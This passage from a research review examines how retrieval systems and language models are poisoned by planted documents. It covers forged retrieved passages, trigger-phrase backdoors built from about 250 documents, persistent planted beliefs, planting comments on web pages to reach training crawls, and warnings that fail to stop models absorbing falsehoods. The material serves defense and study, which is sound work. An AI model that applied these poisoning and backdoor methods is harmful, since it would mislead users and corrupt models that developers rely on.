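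Debate has no certificate, and a planted document can influence agents assigned to honest documents because the agents read a summary of one another's answers. RobustRAG's isolation prevents this. A forger can also write a document that argues well. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted one passage among the ten retrieved for each question. The passage attributed the correct answer to many outdated sources and claimed that the latest data confirmed a false one. Among questions that each system had answered correctly without the attack, the forgery succeeded 81.9 percent of the time against ordinary retrieval and 45.5 percent against debate. When the passage merely stated the false answer, the rates were 49.3 and 44.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

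Korn also found that debate was much less accurate than ordinary retrieval on clean data. It answered 56.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 92.0 percent for ordinary retrieval, and gave no definite answer to 41.4 percent. Korn warns that this may understate what debate can do, because the tests used GPT-5-mini instead of the models in the original code, and the agents saw one another's raw replies instead of the judge's summaries. The result is better evidence that debate is sensitive to such details than that it always reduces accuracy this much.

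### When most of the passages are planted

In a data void such as bixonimania, every search result would have supported the hoax, so a vote among them would not have helped. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, arguing that when planted passages outnumber useful genuine ones, even a person could not answer correctly from the passages alone. RobustRAG's certified accuracy drops to zero when five of ten passages are planted.

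Many tests stay well below that level. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines a model's internal representations of several sampled sets of passages, plants one passage in eight by default. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a much higher proportion. Part of its defense assigns more trust to a passage if its words resemble those of the other retrieved passages. This signal favors planted passages once they contain most of the words, which can happen with a minority of passages if they are long. When 80 percent of passages were planted, one of them was the most trusted for 63 percent of the questions in one dataset, and for 32 and 12 percent in two others. These errors occurred even though the software recognized planted passages by a label and lowered their scores, which the paper acknowledges was unrealistic.

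Xiang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of planted passages before the vote. Some filters do this by removing clusters of suspiciously similar documents, although *GuardRAG* (2026) warns that honest documents that closely agree can also look coordinated. Another remedy is to have the system read far more passages. One of Korn's systems wrote code to search and compare about 2,600 passages per question, and it reduced the forgery's success rate to 24.4 percent. Korn could not tell whether the extra passages or the method of comparison caused the reduction. Neither remedy helps much in a data void, where a wider search finds either more copies of the hoax or nothing relevant. In that case, the safest response may be to decline to answer.

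### When few documents are right

The local resident who saw that the Tarnholt gate was closed may have written the only honest page about it. If the system retrieves ten passages, and one planted passage contradicts hers while the other eight are irrelevant, the vote is 1 to 1. RobustRAG's keyword rule would keep the keywords from both answers, and the model would have to choose between them without seeing either passage. If all ten were informative and nine repeated the false story, the rule would discard anything that only she had reported.

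Debate is the main remedy researchers have proposed for this problem, because it gives a lone document its own agent. Wang and colleagues tested it with questions that had two valid answers, one of which always had a single supporting document. As support for the other answer grew from one document to three, the accuracy of ordinary retrieval fell by up to 8 percent, while the accuracy of debate stayed fairly steady. But none of the documents in that test were false. In another test, each valid answer had one supporting document, and the number of false documents grew from one to three. The accuracy of ordinary retrieval fell by 46 percent. Debate also lost accuracy but remained the most accurate method.

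A minority of documents can be right even when none of the documents is deceptive. If a speed limit changed last week, nine older pages may give the old limit and one new page the correct one. A careful reader would prefer the new page, but Korn's forged passages were presented as updates to exploit this habit. A system that lets newer documents overrule older ones therefore needs evidence of each document's date that a forger could not have written.

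Shen and colleagues weight documents by search rank. In the basic version of their method, however, rank only breaks ties, so three consistent forgeries still outvote one top-ranked genuine page. Counting copies of one source as a single vote would help more, if the software could recognize the copies.

### When the answer needs several documents

Suppose someone asks who was chief engineer at the Tarnholt Dam when the operator last replaced gate 3. One passage gives the year of the replacement, and another lists the chief engineers by year. A model can answer if it reads the two together, but has to say "I don't know" if it reads each one alone. ReliabilityRAG has the same problem, although its model reads several passages together at the end. In the published experiments, the software discards every passage that produced "I don't know" before it looks for contradictions, so it would discard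 both of these passages.

Ordinary retrieval also has more trouble with questions that require several connected facts. *RARE* (2025) tested retrieval systems on questions about finance, economics and policy while altering the questions, the documents or the search results. In most subject areas, the systems handled these changes less well on questions of this kind, and smaller models did worst.

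Xiang and colleagues propose splitting a complex question into simple ones and holding a separate vote on each. For example, the first vote would determine when the operator replaced gate 3, and the second would determine who was chief engineer that year. They have not tested this, and each vote would need a majority of genuine passages. A false year from the first vote would lead to the wrong engineer even if every passage in the second were genuine. If each step had an independent 70 percent chance of qualifying for a certificate, both would qualify 49 percent of the time.

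## Whether more honest training data dilutes a planted falsehood

Companies keep training language models on more text, which may or may not weaken the falsehoods already in the corpus. Suppose a forger gets 250 documents into a corpus, averaging 1,680 tokens each (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read). Together they contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of a corpus of 12 billion tokens but 0.00016 percent of one with 260 billion.

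If a falsehood's effect depends on its share of the corpus, the same planted documents should do much less damage in a larger corpus, and a company can protect its models by collecting more honest text. A forger who needed 0.1 percent of a trillion-token corpus would have to plant a billion tokens. If the effect depends instead on the number of planted documents, the extra text gives no protection. It may even help the forger, because a larger crawl includes more sites where strangers can post.

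### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared these possibilities by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models read 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest of these read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random.

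The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each one contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then hundreds of random tokens. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score that goes up as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

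The backdoor also worked about equally well when the team trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of clean text. These comparisons held model size constant, which matters because larger models learn more from each example, and that could offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

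In another experiment, the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Continued training on clean text alone slowly weakened this backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Why a trigger differs from a false fact

These experiments do not show that 250 documents can make a model believe a false fact. The trigger phrase appears in no honest document, so the clean text has no examples of what should follow it. But a model trained on a planted claim that California is larger than Texas would also train on the atlases and encyclopedias in the corpus that contradict it.

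A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose *m* planted documents give a false answer to a question and *n* honest documents give the true one. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the false answer a probability of

m / (m + n).

This formula does not include the size of the whole corpus. If there are 250 planted documents and 10 honest ones on a question, the false answer gets 96 percent. If the corpus doubles and the honest documents on this question increase to 20, the false answer still gets 93 percent. For a question that 100,000 honest documents answer, the same 250 planted documents give the false answer only 0.25 percent, and doubling the honest documents halves that.

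On this account, the effect of a planted falsehood depends on the planted documents' share of the text about the claim, not their share of the whole corpus. This fits Krestnikov's experiments with coherent errors, in which small models followed whichever rule was more common. Real models may depart from this pattern, because they can give some kinds of source more weight than others and may need many repetitions of a rare fact to learn it.

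### False beliefs that survive later training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to plant beliefs without a trigger. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 percent were planted. The planted documents were short dialogues in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favors the same side. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other fifty were factual, and the assistant always gave the wrong answer.

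The team then turned the models into chatbots with ordinary finetuning, first on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. To measure belief, they asked new questions about the same comparisons and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a reply favoring the planted side than to one favoring the other. The poisoned models favored the planted side more often than clean models did, on both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas covers 121,500 square miles and California 126,500, though Texas is about 1.6 times as large as California.

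This shows that planted text can overturn a well-known fact, but the experiment used a very large amount of it, 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison if the team divided it equally. The corpus may well have contained less than a million tokens of honest text comparing the areas of the two states. The experiment also can't show whether the effect depends on the planted text's share of the corpus or on its absolute amount, because every model trained on the same amounts of clean and planted text. Zhang and colleagues found an effect with only 0.001 percent of the corpus planted, but they tested that rate only on a gibberish backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues used.

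### How often a planted comment reaches the corpus

Planted text can affect training only if it gets into the corpus, and companies discard most of what they crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would survive this filtering. Without posting anything on real sites, they copied pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced the readers' comments with planted ones, and processed the copies with the software used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus.

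They found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept the planted comment in 71.9 percent of cases. Filters then removed most of the pages. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8 percent, a language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 percent of the remainder, which leaves about 5.5 percent. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page would reach the corpus is therefore

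0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.) At that rate, getting 250 planted documents into a corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

The first factor is probably too high because it counts every page with comments, including those that require an account. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent, let people post without one. If only those pages were usable, the result would fall to about 0.03 percent. The simulation also left out moderators and spam protection. The last factor seems harder for a forger to improve. When the team had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using the filters' output as feedback, the survival rate did not rise significantly.

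Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of pages is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. But this figure doesn't measure the proportion of planted text in a finished corpus. The planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, a small part of most web pages, so their share of the words would be lower than their share of the pages. But the filters discard most other pages too, which raises the share of any planted text that survives.

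Adding text from other sources reduces the influence of any single site, as Wikipedia's small share illustrates. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a forger could poison 0.27 percent of an earlier corpus through Wikipedia, which made up 4.3 percent of it. A larger corpus helps less against falsehoods planted in comments, because a larger crawl also brings in more pages that accept comments.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text. False claims that one product or company is better than another survived in 65.3 percent of the rewritten documents, but gibberish backdoors, the kind of text that Souly and colleagues planted, survived in only 1.2 percent.

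### How planted comments change a model's preferences

Graf and colleagues also trained models on controlled amounts of planted text. Each corpus promoted one side of a single comparison: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The team then tested whether each model gave new statements favoring the promoted company a higher probability than the same statements with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text did so 51 to 57 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this rate, averaged over the three comparisons, before and after instruction tuning (finetuning on sample requests and replies). The corpus sizes follow from the team's ratio of about 40 tokens per parameter.

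| Parameters | Tokens in corpus | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% planted | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
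| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The amount of planted text predicts the shift better than its share of the corpus. At the lowest rate, the shift before tuning grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, even though the planted share is the same. The smallest model at the 0.01 percent rate read about 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001 percent rate read about 284,000. Their shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the planted share was ten times as high in the smaller corpus. Across all fifteen results, the shift rises almost steadily with the number of planted tokens and levels off at about 20 points.

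This supports the view that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data, but with two reservations. The models grew along with the corpora, so the pattern may be partly due to larger models learning more from each example. Also, the comparisons were mostly matters of opinion on which the clean models were close to evenly split. Honest documents rarely contain arguments that Renault is better than Citroën for rural driving, so there was little honest text to counteract the planted text.

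Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept 40 percent of its shift and the largest only 14 percent. The 2 or 3 points left in the largest model may be little more than noise, since each comparison used 20 test items and the remaining shift does not rise consistently with the dose. When the team removed the labels that made the planted text look like a conversation, the largest model's shift was 18.2 points before tuning and −0.3 after.

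Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted beliefs survived two stages of finetuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Exposure to more planted text does not seem to explain this. At the 0.1 percent rate, the largest model in Graf's experiments was trained on about 52 million tokens promoting a single company, while Zhang's models saw perhaps a million for each comparison. The two teams used different finetuning data, and Zhang's larger models were trained on less text for their size, but neither study tests whether these differences matter. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is risky to assume that finetuning will remove a planted belief.

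### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in a copy of the Pile, a widely used training corpus. According to the technology site TechSpot, they used GPT-3.5 to write the false text and replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant information on one of three medical topics. Models trained on the altered corpora produced more misinformation about that topic and more harmful content on untargeted medical subjects.

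When the team reduced the misinformation to 0.001 percent of the training data, more than 7 percent of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Some of those errors might have occurred without any planted text, but NYU Langone, the medical center where the researchers work, reports that the risk of medical harm was significantly greater at this level.

The first two percentages refer to text on one topic, while the last refers to the whole corpus. The three topics accounted for about 4.5 percent of the Pile's documents. If each made up a third of that, replacing 0.5 percent of the material on one topic would change only about 0.0075 percent of the corpus.

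These results seem to contradict the idea that honest text protects well-documented subjects, since honest material on the chosen topic outweighed the planted material by about 200 to 1. A difference in measurement may partly explain this. A model that usually gives the right answer can still occasionally repeat a minority claim, and a count of harmful answers will include those cases. The tests of Texas against California counted a falsehood only if the model preferred it to the truth.

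A well-documented subject can also include claims that hardly anyone has written about. NYU Langone describes a fabricated study on the safety of performing a craniotomy, an operation that opens the skull, without anesthesia. Thousands of honest articles about brain surgery might mention anesthesia without arguing that it is necessary, because no surgeon doubts it. Few of them would then directly contradict a planted study that claimed it was unnecessary.

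The standard medical benchmarks did not show which models had been trained on the misinformation, so a developer who relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that honest text had diluted the falsehoods. Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers with software that compares medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the software caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content from poisoned models.

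If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, a screen with that sensitivity would catch about 64 of them and miss 6. Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, however. If the screen also flagged 5 percent of the 930 sound answers, it would raise about 47 false alarms. The screen works the same way however much planted text the model was trained on, but it depends on relationships that someone has already recorded, so it should work better for common drugs than for a newly invented disease.

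### When the share matters and when the number does

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect both patterns. The paper's simplified learner estimates *P* separate quantities from *D* examples. Each example carries information about one quantity, chosen at random, and a fraction ε of the examples are poisoned. On average, each quantity therefore has (1 − ε)D/P clean examples and εD/P poisoned ones. A cap, τ, limits how far any single example can move an estimate.

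When a learner has only a few examples per quantity and poison is rare, most quantities receive no poisoned example. A quantity that receives one has too few clean examples to outweigh it, so its estimate shifts in proportion to τ and its squared error is proportional to τ². The squared error is zero for the other quantities. Since the proportion of affected quantities grows with ε, the average squared error grows as ετ².

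When each quantity has very many examples, every estimate draws on both clean and poisoned ones. The poison then moves each estimate only by an amount proportional to ετ, so the average squared error grows as (ετ)². With ε = 0.01 and τ = 10, and ignoring constants, this error is 1 when clean examples are scarce and 0.01 when they are plentiful.

The learner can reduce this damage by lowering the cap, but a lower cap also discards information from unusual clean examples. Halder and colleagues calculate the best compromise. With the best cap, the error caused by poisoning grows as

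ε^(q/(q + 2)) when clean examples are scarce, and

ε^(2 − 2/q) when they are plentiful,

where *q* describes how quickly extreme clean examples become rarer. For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth then reduces the error by a factor of 10 when clean examples are scarce and by a factor of 100 when they are plentiful. Dilution helps in both cases, but much less where there is little honest data.

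The theory suggests that when a subject has few honest documents, each planted forgery keeps much of its effect, so the number of forgeries matters most. With plenty of honest documents, the effect of each forgery would shrink toward its share of the text. The backdoor experiments are an extreme case of scarce honest data, because no clean document contains the trigger.

Applying the theory to facts is an inference. Halder and colleagues measured how gibberish and language-switching documents affected the general quality of a model's predictions, not its beliefs. They also acknowledge that the link between their simplified learner and real language models depends on unproven assumptions. The theory still helps explain why a bigger corpus may not protect obscure subjects. If a new crawl doubles both the number of honest documents and the number of subjects they cover, the average number of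 honest documents per subject stays the same.

### Well-documented and obscure subjects

More honest training data should dilute a planted falsehood about a well-documented fact, such as the relative size of Texas and California, because what matters is the planted text's share of all the text that bears on the claim. The figure of 250 documents from the backdoor experiments does not carry over to such facts. Zhang and colleagues did overturn one, but probably with far more planted text than 250 documents. Dilution offers less protection against claims that honest writers rarely bother to contradict, such as the claim that brain surgery without anesthesia is safe.

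For an obscure subject, the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. A made-up name like bixonimania resembles a trigger because no honest document shows what should follow it. The same problem can affect whole languages. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text could more easily saturate the web in languages with less text online, so people who train models for those languages face a greater risk.

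Planting an obscure fact could still take far more or far fewer than 250 documents, because learning a fact differs from learning to produce gibberish. None of these experiments varied the number of honest documents about the same claim while keeping the planted documents fixed, which would be the most direct test. The largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters. Later finetuning may remove some planted beliefs, as it did in Graf's larger models.

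A developer worried about the Tarnholt story would therefore gain little from adding a billion pages about other things. A few dozen honest pages about the gate's actual condition in March 2019 could do more, unless the forger had planted hundreds of false ones.

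## Whether models heed warnings that a document is false

Experiments suggest that warning a model that a document is false helps a good deal when the document is in the model's input, but very little when the model is training on it. A developer who knows that the Tarnholt article is false could leave it in the corpus with a warning attached, much as scientific journals keep some retracted papers online under a notice. Some planted documents even carry their own warnings, as the first bixonimania preprint did.

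### Training on documents that carry warnings

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, invented six false claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true. They then added several sentences to the beginning and end of each document, warning that the story was fabricated and that readers should not believe it.

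The team finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim and measured belief as the share of answers that treated the claim as true. Some questions were designed to expose a model that was only repeating the text. Average belief rose from 2.5 percent before finetuning to 88.6 percent afterward. Finetuning on the same documents without warnings raised it to 92.4 percent, so the warnings lowered belief by less than 4 points.

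The model could understand the warnings. When the same documents were in its input instead of its training data, belief was only 15.3 percent.

Repeating the warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. In one example from Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, someone who runs 100 meters in 12 seconds asked who would win a race against Sheeran, and models trained on the documents with warnings answered that Sheeran would win "by a massive margin".

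Other labels worked no better. Mayne and colleagues labeled the documents as fiction, as the work of an unreliable source such as a debunked conspiracy website, or as having a 3 percent chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, average belief rose from 12 percent to more than 97 percent with every label.

Two changes did help. Adding specific corrections, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced average belief to 39.9 percent, though it stayed higher for the more plausible claims. Putting the negation in the same sentence as the claim worked much better. When the documents said that Sheeran "did not win", or otherwise described a claim as a myth throughout, belief was 0 percent for one of the two claims tested and 7 percent for the other.

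The 7 percent came from a claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, is a dentist. After training on documents that said he was not a dentist, the model denied the claim in open-ended answers but still tended to fill in a blank with "dentist". Excluding words about dentistry from the training penalty lowered the figure to 1.6 percent. Even a well-worded denial can therefore lead a model to associate a name with a falsehood if it has no other information about the person.

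An informal follow-up that one experimenter posted online initially seemed to show that some framings work. Attributing the story to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who denied it, reduced the model's belief considerably more than plainly stating that the document was false. But the experiment tested only one claim, and the experimenter later agreed that much of the difference came from the wording. Any mention of athletics or medals in the warning seemed to matter, which suggests that the model had learned to reject that particular claim rather than to heed warnings in general.

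### Why training can ignore a warning

If a document warns that a story is false and then says that Sheeran won, a model trained on it still has to predict "Sheeran". The model could do so by learning that Sheeran won, or by learning that documents with such warnings say he won, while continuing to treat the claim as false everywhere else.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the second solution was possible, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They finetuned a model on documents with repeated warnings, together with answers to 150 questions about the claim that did not affirm it. The model learned to deny the eruption in conversation, and it predicted unseen documents of this kind as well as it did without the extra answers, with its average penalty falling from 2.00 to 1.12 in both cases. When the team removed those answers and continued training on the documents, the model's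 belief in the eruption rose quickly.

The two solutions fit the documents equally well, so the data alone cannot explain why training moves from one to the other. Mayne and colleagues attribute the shift to an inductive bias, a tendency of the learning process to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well, but they do not explain where the bias comes from. A negation inside the sentence avoids the problem, probably because the model must then predict "not" whenever it reproduces the claim.

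### How deeply models absorb a planted claim

Slocum and colleagues, whose finetuned models defended many implanted falsehoods in debate, also compared finetuning with two other ways of making a model accept a claim. One was a persuasive system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation. The other was direct editing, which changes the weights that store a particular association. The system prompt is a useful comparison with retrieval because both leave the weights unchanged.

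One of their 24 claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how widely the model applied the claim, the team asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether it would still repeat the claim when challenged, they also told it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles.

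Direct editing with AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly all of these tests. AlphaEdit replaces one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories with causes and consequences, so they had to split each story into single-sentence facts. The edited models often learned one aspect of a story without connecting it to the rest, and more edits did not reliably help.

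To prompt models with each claim, the team had Claude write 20 system prompts and used the most effective one. The prompted models applied most claims in code and estimates about as readily as the finetuned models, but abandoned them more often when challenged. A falsehood in a model's input can therefore affect its work as much as one in its weights, but it is easier to correct.

Measurements of internal activity give a less consistent picture. In Slocum's experiments, ordinary truth probes usually classified the false claims as true after either prompting or finetuning. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead translated activity in a model's middle layers into the words it makes more likely. The original Qwen3-8B model showed far more activity linked to words such as "false" and "wrong" when its prompt contained a false fact than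 when it contained no fact. Models finetuned on documents about one false fact showed the same activity for other false facts, but not for the one they had learned. These findings fit the behavioral results better than the ordinary probes' classifications do, although the absence of activity linked to words like "false" doesn't prove that a model accepts a claim.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to find any consistent difference between true and false statements, testing each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended. A developer using this method to find planted beliefs would therefore tend to miss the ones that are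 hardest to notice by other means. The probes may also have responded to wording rather than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

### What made finetuning succeed

On most measures, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before finetuning explained about 60 percent of the variation in belief between claims. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but blatant falsehoods needed more.

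The variety of documents mattered as well as the number. When Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but used fewer different prompts to write them, models still affirmed the claim when asked directly but applied it less in related reasoning. If this result holds outside that setting, the article, log page, newsletter and interview in the Tarnholt file might affect a model's wider reasoning more than the same number of copies of the article would.

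Models believed the invented story substantially more when the documents were more consistent with it and stated the claim more directly. Realism mattered much less. The original model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, yet still came to believe their claims when trained on them. Giving models detailed information about the finetuning technique did not prevent this either.

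Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every document saying that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both disclaimers lowered the model's belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognized that they were not. In Mayne's experiments, which used longer and more frequent warnings, models came to believe even blatant falsehoods.

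One kind of instruction did prevent the model from absorbing a claim. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that began with an instruction summarizing the false story and telling the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer affirmed the story. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A simpler possibility is that the model could read the story in the instruction and so had little need to store it in its weights.

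Mayne's team saw something similar in a short experiment they left out of their paper. They put a description of the false claim in the user's message, excluded that description from the training loss, and trained the model to reply with a complete false document. The model did not come to believe the claim. But either result would be hard to turn into a safeguard for a large corpus, because someone would first have to identify and describe each false claim.

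### Warnings about text in the model's input

A warning in a model's input can make a large difference, as the fall to 15.3 percent in Mayne's test suggests, but it does not necessarily cancel the text's influence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining influence in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". The models answered each question hundreds of times, so the team could estimate how much the hint changed the log-odds of the suggested option, defined as log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the option's probability.

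In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, attributing the hint to a dog raised the log-odds of the hinted option by at least 2 on average. A rise of 2 takes an option from 25 percent to about 71 percent. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average rise was still about 0.44, enough to take an option from 25 to 34 percent. Guo and colleagues also put hints from a professor and a dog inside an imitation of a retrieved web passage. An explicit warning not to trust the passage reduced its effect by about 1 to 2 log-odds units but left it well above zero.

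They compared the models with a rational reader by stating how accurate the source was. Suppose a source names the correct option with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names X with probability *r* if X is correct and (1 − *r*)/3 if X is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the hint should change the log-odds of X by

log[3r / (1 − r)].

A hint from a source that is right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, should not change the log-odds of the hinted answer, and a hint from a less accurate source should lower them. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should add 5.89 to the log-odds. It added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, and both models moved toward the hint even when the prompt said the source was never right.

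A direct denial worked much better. When the professor said that the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, which would lower an option's probability from 25 percent to about 1.5 percent in Qwen and 7 percent in Gemma. A negation attached directly to the claim was also the most effective kind in Mayne's training experiments. But Guo's models have only a few billion parameters, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the test on large ones, so the results may overstate how much a distrusted passage influences a leading model.

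A model may not see the warning. If it retrieves a passage from the middle of a retracted paper, the passage may describe the findings without including the retraction notice at the top of the paper.

### Learning which sources to trust

Models might ignore warnings because ordinary training gives them little practice in using labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, points out that language models normally train on text without any record of who published it, so they have to distinguish sources mainly by style.

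In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a model can learn to trust a label. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and finetuned Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of text. The first was definitions that identified the person behind an alias, for instance that "xyz" is Cleopatra. The second was questions and answers about that person, for instance that "xyz" was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and those with the second always contradicted them.

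The team then finetuned the model on definitions of new aliases, without any answers to show which were correct. The model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable string. Nothing else distinguished the two strings, so the model must have learned in the first stage to make more use of text with that string. The team calls this implicit meta-learning.

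The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. Contrary to the simple account, in a test that asked for the name behind an alias, definitions with a string the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable string. The authors could not explain this result, which disappeared when they combined the two stages of training.

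Learned trust can also help a deceiver who has built up a record of accuracy. In a variation, the reliable string introduced correct definitions 95 percent of the time and false ones otherwise, while the unreliable string did the reverse. The model absorbed the false definitions from the usually reliable source more than the true ones from the usually unreliable source, even though the training answers showed which definitions were right.

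Sutradhar and Roger deliberately taught a model a stronger form of trust. They finetuned it on documents about up to 10,000 invented facts, with each document's fact in a labeled field before the text. They then put new false facts in the field and asked simple questions about them. The share of answers that used the fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave them up more easily when challenged than a model finetuned on only one fact. Even so, a model evidently can learn to accept whatever appears under a particular label, which is dangerous if a forger can write in that field.

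Models do not seem to learn reliably from ordinary text to trust claims according to the authority of their source. Slocum and colleagues revised their false documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented, or missing, and this made no difference to how firmly finetuning implanted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Apparent authority seemed to matter much more in the MisBelief and medical experiments, where the false text was in the model's input.

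Nobody seems to have repeated the Krasheninnikov experiment at pretraining scale. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites another small study, by Berglund and colleagues, which also found that models absorb more from reliable sources. Researchers have also pretrained models with labels, such as web addresses, at the start of each document. *KoCo* (2026), which labels text by its source and its place in a wider body of knowledge, reports a significant improvement on TruthfulQA when the model answers under a label for a reliable source. This is encouraging, but TruthfulQA does not test resistance to documents planted under a trusted label.

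### Fact-checks, retractions and debunking articles

It is safest for a developer who knows that a document is false to remove it from the training data instead of labeling it. Models can understand a warning when they read it, so a developer could use a model to screen documents before training and discard those marked as retracted or fabricated. This would catch the bixonimania preprint that states it is made up, but not a forgery with no such disclosure.

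Retracted papers may already be causing this problem. In an online discussion, Mayne's team described rough early tests in which models repeated the conclusions of retracted papers when asked about the subject, but reported the retractions when asked about the papers themselves. The team did not publish these tests as a finding because the training data may also have included copies without the retraction notice and articles discussing the papers.

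The wording of a fact-check's denial may affect what a model learns from it. Some fact-checks quote a false claim in full and give the verdict in a separate sentence, much like the documents that misled Mayne's models. "No gate jammed at the Tarnholt Dam on 4 March 2019; gate 3 stayed closed all day" should be safer training text than "Gate 3 jammed open for six hours. This claim is false." Developers who already rewrite web pages before training could put the negation in the same sentence as the claim, but these experiments did not test this on real fact-checks.

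Articles that deny a claim can also counteract documents that assert it. One of Mayne's co-authors recalled an unpublished experiment in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. Belief in the more blatant falsehoods ended up near zero. This account is from memory and does not cover plausible claims, but it suggests that well-worded debunking articles do more than dilute the false documents.

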